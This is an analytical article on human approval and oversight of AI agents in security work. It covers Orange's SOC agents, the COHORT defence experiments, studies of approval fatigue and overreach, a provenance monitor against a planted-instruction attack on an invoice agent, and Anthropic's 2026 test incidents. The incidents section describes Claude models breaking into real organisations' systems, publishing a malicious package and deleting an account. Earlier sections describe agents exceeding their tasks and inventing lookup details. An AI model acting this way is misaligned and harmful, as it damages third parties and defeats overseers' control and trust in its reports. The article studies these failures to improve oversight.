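The equipment in the sample message, `upf-fr-paris-04`, is on the sensitive list, so the sample policy would require a person to approve the new rule, however confident the agents were. The case arrives in the team's chat program with the agents' full reasoning, and the analyst can approve it, dismiss it or investigate further. The action waits for the analyst's decision, as it does during an approval pause in the OpenAI Agents SDK, but the analyst sees much more information than the SDK's default fields provide. Berroubache wants escalation to be a normal output of the system. He says a team whose plan is "the analyst can always intervene" doesn't really have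 human oversight yet. The same criticism applies to CAI's Ctrl+C.

Both articles say that an action over the blast-radius limit goes to an analyst, but the sample policy rejects the action, so no analyst has to decide. In a serious attack, the only effective containment may disrupt many customers. Rejecting it avoids an outage but may let the attack continue, and a person should make that choice.

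The other problem is that the agent proposing an action also estimates its blast radius and its own confidence. An agent that wrongly reports a blast radius of 0.1% and a confidence of 0.95 will get its containment action approved. OPA applies the rules reliably, but it can't detect wrong estimates. A separate program could calculate the blast radius from the network inventory instead. Orange already has a similar separation for configuration changes, which only the reviewer can mark as validated.

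The second check is Kyverno, a program that inspects changes to the server cluster and can reject them even after the reviewer has approved them. One rule rejects software from outside the company's registry. Another rejects network settings that admit traffic from everywhere, which an agent might propose to fix a connection problem. Berroubache advises operators to assume that a safety rule is insufficient until someone has tried to defeat it.

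### What the log contains

Each agent logs the trace identifier, its own identity, its MCP calls and its token count. Separate counters show how often the reviewer approves, rejects or escalates. The prompts, tool lists and policies are versioned in Git, so an auditor can find out which rules applied on a given day. During development, the team walked a colleague through one automated decision in about 15 minutes. Berroubache thinks it would have taken a day without the shared trace identifier.

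Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, asks whether security teams that know what an agent is allowed to do can also prove what it did. Orange's log would provide much of that proof, but the published list of its fields doesn't include the tools' replies or the name of the analyst who approved an action. An auditor would need both.

### The 40% and twelvefold figures

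According to InfoQ, the mean times to detect and respond to an incident each fell by about 40%. The human work needed for a new detection rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. The agents wrote more than 80 rules, which people spot-checked.

The 40% figure comes from an internal evaluation that compared the new system with the operator's previous one on the same types of incident. InfoQ doesn't report absolute times or the number of incidents, so readers can't tell whether the system saved minutes or days, or how much the results varied. The new system also includes the statistical filter, so the language models may not account for all of the improvement.

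The twelvefold figure counts human time per rule. The difference is 2.75 hours per rule, or 220 hours for 80 rules, which is five and a half weeks of one person's work. But Berroubache says nobody would otherwise have written these rules, so the benefit is better coverage rather than saved labour. Engineers also have to maintain the policy and audit the agents' output. Berroubache admits he underestimated how long the policy would take to write.

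He thinks the most important measure is the time between a new threat appearing in the wild and the SOC having a rule for it. InfoQ doesn't report that time, how many of the 80 rules raised false alarms, or what share of cases went to analysts. The system handles hundreds of cases a day, so even a small share could keep several people busy.

### COHORT: repeating the attack

OPA can check whether the policy permits an action, but not whether the action will work. Berroubache would now add a separate auditor to check after each action whether it had the intended effect. *COHORT* describes a way to check this before deployment.

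The researchers built copies of a small, a medium and a large company network, with firewalls, routers and switches that run the manufacturers' real software. An attack program called Caldera starts from a machine it already controls and follows one of four fixed scripts: data theft, ransomware, theft through DNS (the system that looks up internet names) or movement from one machine to another.

A cycle runs as follows:

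1. Caldera carries out the attack and records which steps succeed.
2. The *suggester* agent reads that record and proposes a defence.
3. The *implementer* turns the proposal into at most 20 device commands.
4. The *critic* looks for errors and can send the commands back, for up to five rounds.
5. Caldera repeats the same attack, and the *judge* compares the two results.
6. Two probes check that ordinary connections still work.

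The effectiveness of a defence is the share of attack steps that succeed before it is applied minus the share that succeed afterwards. The data-theft script has five steps: create a folder, find sensitive files, copy them, compress them and upload them. If all five succeed at first and a defence blocks only the upload, its effectiveness is 100% − 80% = 20 percentage points.

COHORT counts a defence as successful if its effectiveness is above zero and both probes pass. A defence that disrupts only a minor step can therefore count, so the success rate is not the share of attacks that COHORT stopped. When the researchers kept the successful defences in place and added more, the full team's combined effectiveness levelled off at about 52 percentage points by the fourth defence.

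### What separate roles and the critic add

The researchers compared the full team with a single agent that suggests, implements and checks its own defences and with a team that ignores the critic's feedback. All three used GPT-5.4 mini and had up to ten attempts per run.

| Arrangement | Runs | Attempts | Successful defences | Both probes passed | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
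| Single agent | 60 | 600 | 10.7% | 92.0% | $0.09 | 60 s |
| Team without critic's feedback | 60 | 599 | 38.6% | 94.3% | $0.22 | 96 s |
| Full team | 59 | 583 | 46.7% | 88.0% | $0.47 | 124 s |

The separate roles account for about three quarters of the improvement, and their effect is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁴). The evidence for the critic is weaker (p = 0.036). Even if its feedback made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments. Among the four attacks, the critic's benefit was statistically significant only for ransomware, where it added 14.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for theft through DNS.

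The critic also made the defences more aggressive, so they broke legitimate connections more often, and it more than doubled the cost. About 90 cents pays for ten attempts by the single agent, four by the team without feedback or two by the full team. The single agent found at least one successful defence within ten attempts in 78% of runs. If attempts were independent and equally difficult, the team without feedback would succeed at least once in four attempts 86% of the time, and the full team would succeed at least once in two attempts 72% of the time. Both estimates are probably somewhat high, since some attacks are harder to stop than others. On a tight budget, the separate roles seem worth paying for, but the critic does not. The critic makes more sense if each test is slow or expensive, because a larger share of the full team's attempts succeed.

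### What the connection check misses

The two probes start from the compromised machine. One pings another machine on the internal network, and the other requests a page from the internet. Both must succeed, so a defender can't use the easiest way to stop an attack, which is to cut the machine off completely. The defenders on the simulated company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* would have failed such a check, because they stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable.

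But two probes cover very little of what a company does on its network. They would not detect slow connections, a broken application or a problem on another machine. They are also a poor check on the kind of defence that worked best. Roughly nine in ten of the full team's successful defences restricted programs, permissions or logins on a machine rather than filtering network traffic. Some, for example, stopped users from running `curl`, a common program for transferring data. A ping and a web request can still succeed after that change, but a nightly backup that relies on `curl` would fail.

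A better check would include the organisation's routine work, such as logging in as an ordinary employee, opening a shared file, sending an email and running the backup. Someone who knows the business has to choose these tasks, but only once, because the same tasks can be used to check many defences.

### When a machine test can replace a person

The defences that failed are the strongest evidence that repeating a known attack is a better way to check whether a rule blocks it than asking someone to read the rule. Of the full team's 139 attempts to filter traffic at network devices, only 5.8% succeeded. Many of the rules were correct as written and followed good practice, but the implementer had put them on the wrong device or after another rule that already let the traffic through. The critic couldn't detect this from the commands. An engineer reviewing the same commands for approval might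 well miss it too, though the researchers didn't compare COHORT with human experts.

The answer applies only to that attack. Caldera follows its script, so a defence can succeed by disabling one program that the script needs, but a real attacker could switch to another program. The suggester also receives the record of the attack that the judge will repeat, so it could tailor a defence to the test. The researchers tried to limit this by instructing the suggester to propose only reusable controls.

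A team can reasonably let a test replace human approval if the test measures the harm that matters, the test network closely resembles the real one, the agent can't influence the evidence, and someone can quickly undo the action. A new detection rule nearly meets these conditions, because engineers can test it on recorded traffic, it blocks nothing, and they can withdraw it if it causes trouble. But a false-alarm rate of 0.5% still means 500 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless events. At Orange, the agent that writes the rule also supplies the test cases. Someone else should choose the test data, because the rule and the agent's test cases may contain the same misunderstanding.

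Test results alone are a weaker basis for containing an attack on equipment that serves customers. No copy of a network contains all of its customers' traffic, and a test can't show how large an outage is acceptable to stop an attack. The test result is better used as evidence for the person who approves the action. COHORT's researchers also want engineers to review every defence before deployment. They consider isolating the test network essential too, because one of their routine runs exposed a known weakness that can let a program escape from its container.

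### Setting autonomy task by task

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for a SOC, from manual work to full autonomy. Each level has a human role and a threshold for how much the SOC must trust the AI with the task. The level is chosen for each task according to its complexity, its risk and how critical it is to the business, whereas CAI's scale ranks a whole product by the phases of work it covers.

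This fits Orange's system better than a single label would, because the system can deploy a rule on ordinary equipment by itself but needs an analyst's approval to deploy the same rule on `upf-fr-paris-04`. Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their levels with a language-model assistant in a simulated SOC. To set a trust threshold for real work, a team also needs to know how often its agent is wrong.

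### Fast verdicts on real alerts

In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) report a first, very small test of a single agent that helps with alert triage. The researchers, from George Mason University and the University of South Florida, built the agent and worked as junior analysts in a university SOC. The agent ran on a local model with about 20 billion parameters and could search the SOC's logs and VirusTotal, a database of suspicious files and addresses. The researchers gave it ten real alert tickets and also investigated each one by hand.

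The agent found relevant threat information for eight of the ten tickets. With so few tickets, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide for setting a threshold. The agent produced its summaries in seconds, but the researchers didn't time the analysts under controlled conditions, so the study can't show how much time the agent saves.

In the other two cases, the agent invented details such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, looked them up and put the results in its report. Such errors can be convincing because the lookups are real. The researchers noticed them only because they had logged every tool call. A simple program could catch many of these errors by checking that each address or fingerprint in a lookup appears in the ticket or in an earlier tool result. Running this check on every ticket would give the analyst more time to review the agent's reasoning.

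Vuksan (2026) argues in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* that quick AI verdicts need stronger evidence before an agent closes an alert. In his example, attackers breached 3CX, a maker of business phone software, and hid malicious code in the company's own application. An agent that checks only whether a program comes from a known supplier would have wrongly cleared it. The agent's advice to close the Lisbon alert has a similar weakness, because an attacker in control of the employee's usual laptop would have left the same records. Evidence that would look different in a real attack, such as a list of the programs running on the laptop, should count for more.

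Mohsin and colleagues cite a study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Even an imperfect summary from an agent is an improvement for an alert that nobody would have read. Letting an agent close alerts is riskier, because a person may never see one that was closed by mistake.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, but those duties probably don't apply to an agent that only does security work. The high-risk list includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, which could plausibly include a 5G core. However, recital 55 of the original Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from that category. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding by themselves, and it's arguable whether "solely" covers an agent that can also reconfigure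 the network. An agent that monitors how employees behave at work might fall under a different high-risk category. In any case, the duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It also clarifies the Act's scope, so operators should check the amended text. The regulation moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has mainly gained time.

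## Experiments on human approval of agent actions

Orange's policy sends its most sensitive cases to an analyst, and COHORT's researchers want engineers to review every defence. Both depend on a person recognising a bad proposal. Researchers have started to measure how often people do, mostly by testing members of the public and software workers. The experiments differ too much to rank, but across them people approved from 24% (in the best case) to 86% (in the worst) of the requests that were dangerous or went beyond the task.

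### Three ways to control an overreaching assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, whose planned outcome measures and analysis were public before data collection began. In August 2026, US residents who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions served the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, or actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

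Each participant used one of three permission systems:

- With run-time approval, the participant allowed or denied every action as it came up.
- With automatic review, a language model had allowed eight of the actions in advance and left the other ten to the participant.
- With a written policy, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

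The final sample had 113 participants.

| | Run-time approval | Automatic review | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

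After statistical adjustment, written policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than run-time approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Late in the study, Yan recruited extra participants for the written-policy group only, so not all participants were randomly assigned. Among the first 94, who were, the gap between written policies and run-time approval was 25.0 points (interval 9.8 to 40.2), but only 16 of them wrote policies.

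The automatic condition provides little evidence about automatic blocking, because the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participant. It does show the effect of automatically removing some harmless requests. Seven of the ten remaining prompts were about overreach, compared with seven of 18 under run-time approval. People approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than they did under run-time approval, so the results don't suggest that a shorter list made them stricter.

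### Why the written policies blocked less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most rules therefore postponed the decision. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of those actions.

The 67% approval rate in this group and the 40% rate under run-time approval cover different sets of decisions, so the gap doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless. Under run-time approval, every participant decided on all seven overreaching actions. In the policy group, anyone who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompt about reading messages, so some of the most likely refusals are missing from the 199.

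A fairer comparison counts every "never" as a refusal and every "allow" as an approval, which gives 148 of 245, or 60%. The missing decisions account for roughly 6 of the 26 percentage points between the two rates. Perhaps people relaxed because they had already set rules, but the experiment can't show this because the three systems also differed in the number and timing of their prompts. Participants reported feeling in control with all three.

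Not every approval was a mistake. Under run-time approval, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which is little cause for concern. Without that action, the approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Some people may also have wanted the travel insurance. More worryingly, participants often abandoned limits they had stated themselves. Before the task, participants in the policy group said which kinds of action the assistant should never take. They were later asked 56 times to approve actions they had ruled out, and they approved 24.

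A penetration tester has less freedom than these participants because an action outside the agreed scope is a violation, even if it would be useful.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing many that are nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests probably deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove fatigue. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

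Anthropic also had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task, and at some point in each session it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

A classifier, a model that checks each action against a set of rules, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked 6 of the 116 that it missed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have blocked 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

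Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so part of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than growing fatigue. Even allowing generously for these limitations, 13.6% is very low.

Practitioners describe themselves as more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a subsequent survey of 115. Among the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (people could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so fatigue may do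 less harm where the risk is obvious.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people also click "allow" because they are tired or have a deadline. A system that learns its rules from past approvals could therefore turn a few careless ones into a permanent policy. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee denied several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits.

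### Prompts that don't show the effect

Even a rested and careful reviewer can't judge a request that leaves out important information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including by deleting drives and leaking passwords. Some of the reports describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses rather than actual damage. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. Some reports fall into both groups.

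For example, a prompt may ask for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command is short and looks routine, but it runs whatever the file contains. Another prompt in the study showed a long chain of shell commands that changed one word in a file outside the project folder. A reader would have to decode the whole chain to find that out.

The 105 reports don't show how often human review fails, because people rarely publish a report when they refuse a bad command, and in most of the 105 nobody was reading prompts. Zhong and colleagues think frequent prompts that explain little push users to switch them off.

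One alternative is a file system called YoloFS, which lets the agent work freely but holds its changes until the user has seen a list of the files it added, changed or deleted. YoloFS asks the user in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a login key, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

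A SOC could handle changes to firewall or detection rules this way. An exploit cannot be held back once it has reached a client's server, so exploits in a penetration test would still need approval first.

### A model of reviewer capacity

If each request uses up some attention, asking about more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. An automatic guard gives each action *a* a risk score *s(a)* from 0 to 100. If the score is below a threshold θ, the action runs. Otherwise, the guard escalates it to a person. The model describes that person with these quantities:

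- ℓ, the load: how many requests the reviewer has handled so far
- C, the capacity: how many requests the reviewer can handle before getting worse
- r(ℓ), the reliability: the probability that the reviewer catches a harmful action at load ℓ
- *slope*, how much reliability falls with each request beyond C
- r_min, the floor: the lowest value that reliability can reach

The formula for reliability is

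r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan sets the slope to 0.02 and the floor to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action up to the 25th request, 90% at the 30th, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

In an invented example with those settings, an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, 10 of them harmful. A selective guard escalates only the 25 with the highest scores, which include 8 of the harmful ones. The reviewer is not yet tired and catches all 8, while the other 2 harmful actions run without review.

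A stricter guard escalates 100 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, which arrive as every tenth request:

| Position of the harmful request | 10th | 20th | 30th | 40th | 50th | 60th | 70th, 80th, 90th and 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reviewer catches it | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% each |

On average, the reviewer catches 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.2 of the harmful actions. The stricter guard sends the reviewer four times as many requests, but the reviewer catches about three fewer harmful actions.

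The selective guard does better only because it ranks actions well. If its top 25 had included only 5 of the harmful actions, the strict guard would have done slightly better. A company could also keep the strict guard and divide the 100 requests among four reviewers. Each reviewer would stay within the capacity of 25, so in the model they would catch all 10 harmful actions.

Turan ran a simulation on 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to classify. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated everything. The best setting escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The simulation did not test human reviewers, and the advantage of escalating less follows from Turan's assumption about the shape of the decline.

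The model is also optimistic in assuming that fresh reviewers miss nothing. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the reviewer in the invented example catches 17% up to the 50th request and 5% after that. The reviewer then catches an average of 1.4 harmful actions with the selective guard and 1.1 with the strict one. Fewer requests still help a little, but more than eight of the ten harmful actions get through with either guard.

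### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which, unlike the earlier ones, no single request looks wrong. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor.

1. The agent reads the invoices, which it may do.
2. It reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions.
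3. Following those instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
4. It asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a typical prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The problem is where the file's contents came from. A SOC could have the same problem if an agent is allowed to copy login records into a case file and share case files with an outside contractor. GTG-1002's operators exploited a similar weakness when they split an attack into tasks that looked legitimate.

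To catch such cases, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks the ancestry of every file. If the agent creates a file z′ from inputs z₁ to z_k, the new file inherits all of their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

Knowing that a file came from the raw rows isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a file with only the totals also comes from them. The monitor must also check how the agent produced the file. It returns "violation", "allowed" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

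An approval screen then quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action and the combined effect, with links to the recorded events. In the invoice case, the reviewer would see that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and is about to go to the auditor. The reviewer decides whether to approve the action. Everything on the screen comes from the monitor's own records rather than the agent's description of its work.

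The researchers tested the screen against three simpler ones in a study with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| Screen | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the tool's arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
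| Log in time order | Also the user's restriction and all earlier events | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Combined effect | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all, rather than from the new screen itself. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the screen may have been no better than the log. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, the two did equally badly, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. The study was exploratory. The statements on the screen were always correct, and nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong one.

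The monitor worked better as an automatic gate. In tests with two small language models, unsafe actions occurred in 110 of 240 malicious runs without the gate and in 13 with it. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 of 240.

False alarms could still be a problem in daily use. The monitor detected 89.2% of the violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless checkpoints. If one action in a thousand were a violation, those rates would produce about 47 false alarms for every real detection, and reviewers would soon tire again. The harmless checkpoints resembled attacks, so the false alarm rate on ordinary work may be lower.

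Handoffs make authorisation harder to trace. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that a sub-agent receives another agent's instructions where a user's request would normally be, so every task looks authorised to the sub-agent. The classifier checks the task before the handoff, when it can still compare the task with the user's request, and reviews the sub-agent's actions when the results come back. The second check only adds a warning, so it can't undo those actions.

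### Fewer gates, placed more carefully

Human approval that misses some overreach is still better than none. In Yan's experiment, the 34 people who used run-time approval blocked 60% of the overreach. Without the approval step, all of it would have run. Run-time approval also doesn't depend on someone reacting in time, as live supervision does. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at that year's conference wanted human oversight for high-risk actions, along with separate identities, narrow permissions and audit trails for each agent.

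The argument for moving beyond gates is mainly about scale. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. Suppose a thousand agents each ask ten questions a day and a reviewer spends 33 seconds on each question, the median for the combined-effect screen. The reviews would take 92 hours a day, which would require 12 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. If each person could handle only 25 requests a day before their performance declined, as in the example above, the company would need 400 reviewers.

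In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long hours of supervising automation wear down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They recommend keeping people involved, with clear limits on what an agent may do alone, review of related actions in batches, breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, though they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. This is a position paper and doesn't test these measures together. Planted errors still seem worth the discomfort in a SOC, because otherwise nobody knows how good its approvals are. Orange, for instance, could occasionally send its analysts a proposal with an obviously wrong blast radius.

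Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every file search, or an agent to shut down a hospital's network alone. The two sides disagree about the actions in between. There is a good case for checking these automatically, but automatic checks also make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic considers the classifier an improvement for people who would otherwise turn approval prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

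### How much of this applies to security analysts?

Approval rates from office and coding tasks can't be assumed to apply to security analysts, and it isn't clear whether analysts would do better or worse. Analysts are trained to be suspicious and answer for their decisions, but they also work through long queues of mostly harmless alerts, where fatigue is most likely.

The finding about uninformative prompts probably applies best to security teams, because training can't supply a fact that the screen leaves out. The default approval request in the OpenAI Agents SDK has this problem. The preference for "ask" rules probably applies least, because a security team writes its policy for an organisation, can test it on past incidents and, as at Orange, can have engineers review it.

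Trials with analysts are rare. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there are few empirical studies of how confidence signals affect analysts' decisions. The closest is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which tested a Microsoft agent with 167 security analysts, who each sorted a queue of 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and brief reasons, another got the emails in the same order with no mention of AI, and a third got them in random order. The analysts did not tend to accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious without checking it. However, the agent made no errors on the trial emails, so the researchers couldn't measure whether analysts would catch one. In normal use, the product closes the emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst.

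Research in working SOCs has focused on questions other than human approval of agent actions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes how researchers built an AI assistant for an operational SOC and observed how analysts used it. It also cites an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic incident summaries often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and a model produced together could save effort and were easier to read.

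In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026), two language models drafted response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial company. A program with fixed rules then removed 466 actions that required approval and broke the company's policy, before any analyst would have read them. Adding the same written policy to the prompt had opposite effects on the two models, which supports Orange's decision to keep such rules out of prompts. The study shows a way to shorten an analyst's queue, but it doesn't show how well analysts judge the remaining actions.

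A trial to answer this would give analysts a realistic queue of proposed actions with a few harmful ones hidden in it, vary what the approval screen shows, and count both the harmful actions they approve and the sound ones they refuse. Harmful proposals would have to be rare, because frequent ones would make the analysts unusually alert, so the trial would need many analysts. If each analyst saw only one harmful proposal, researchers would need about 90 analysts per group to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 30% by the usual statistical standards. The groups in the phishing trial had between 52 and 59 participants.

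## Anthropic's 2026 test incidents: finding harm in the record

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of several real organisations during security tests that never paused for human approval. Anthropic found out weeks or months later by searching old transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and changed its explanation of the others. In each run, a single agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without any human turns, so the incidents are evidence about records and supervision, not about handoffs.

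### How the agents reached real systems

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular, a company that tests AI models, had built for Anthropic. The prompts described a fictional target and described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The agents could reach the internet, however, because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. The models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

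| Model | What led it to real systems | What it did there | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | In the most aggressive run, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's server stopped responding |
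| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials that gave it internet access | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

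No supervisor ended any of these attacks. The closest thing to an outside check was PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had published its package. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour.

After the Opus 4.6 agent cut itself off from its target, it used a command to end the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run, so a person watching would have had eight chances to notice that something was wrong.

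### Searching 481 million transcripts

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, when it also stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs.

That was quick, but the earliest break-in had happened in April. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

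The first search, which relied on an AI agent to look through the transcripts, also missed a set of runs with internet access. As SecurityWeek reports, Anthropic found this set in August while compiling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained the Opus 4.6 incident from January. The search had given no warning that these runs were missing. An auditor should start with a complete list of runs and check that the search covers all of them.

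Anthropic then searched much more widely, in two stages:

1. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The transcripts came from security tests, many other evaluations, training and sub-agents' logs.
2. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, that the scan had flagged.

This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. People could not have done the second stage, which would have taken about 2,000 years at the pace of the team that read the penetration-testing frameworks' logs. Many of Anthropic's transcripts are presumably shorter than those logs, but not by enough to make human review feasible.

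The result is reassuring about incidents that resemble the known ones, but it doesn't rule out less serious cases or harm that left no sign of internet access in the transcript. Finding four known incidents is also a fairly weak test of a search. If the search had only a 60% chance of catching each serious incident, it would still find all four about 13% of the time. Anthropic could measure the miss rate by adding transcripts of different kinds of invented incidents and counting how many the search finds.

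Some harm may not be recognisable from a transcript. Anthropic notes that it is hard to tell from the research model's transcript alone that the agent harmed anyone. An investigator may need the owner's help to find out who owned a server and what happened to it.

### Re-running an agent from the record

Because the transcripts were complete, Anthropic's investigators could do more than read them. They could restart a model from a chosen point and change the evidence in front of it. The method works like this:

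1. Cut the transcript just before the action under investigation.
2. Change one thing, for example by adding a certificate that suggests a website is real.
3. Let the model continue from there many times. For longer continuations, another model makes up the tool results.
4. Count how often the model still takes the action, and compare this with re-runs of the unedited transcript.

The three models that Anthropic studied this way responded to different things.

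| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Evidence that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of re-runs instead of about 11%, but acted outside its test environment just as often (about 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
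| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It still engaged the real site in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
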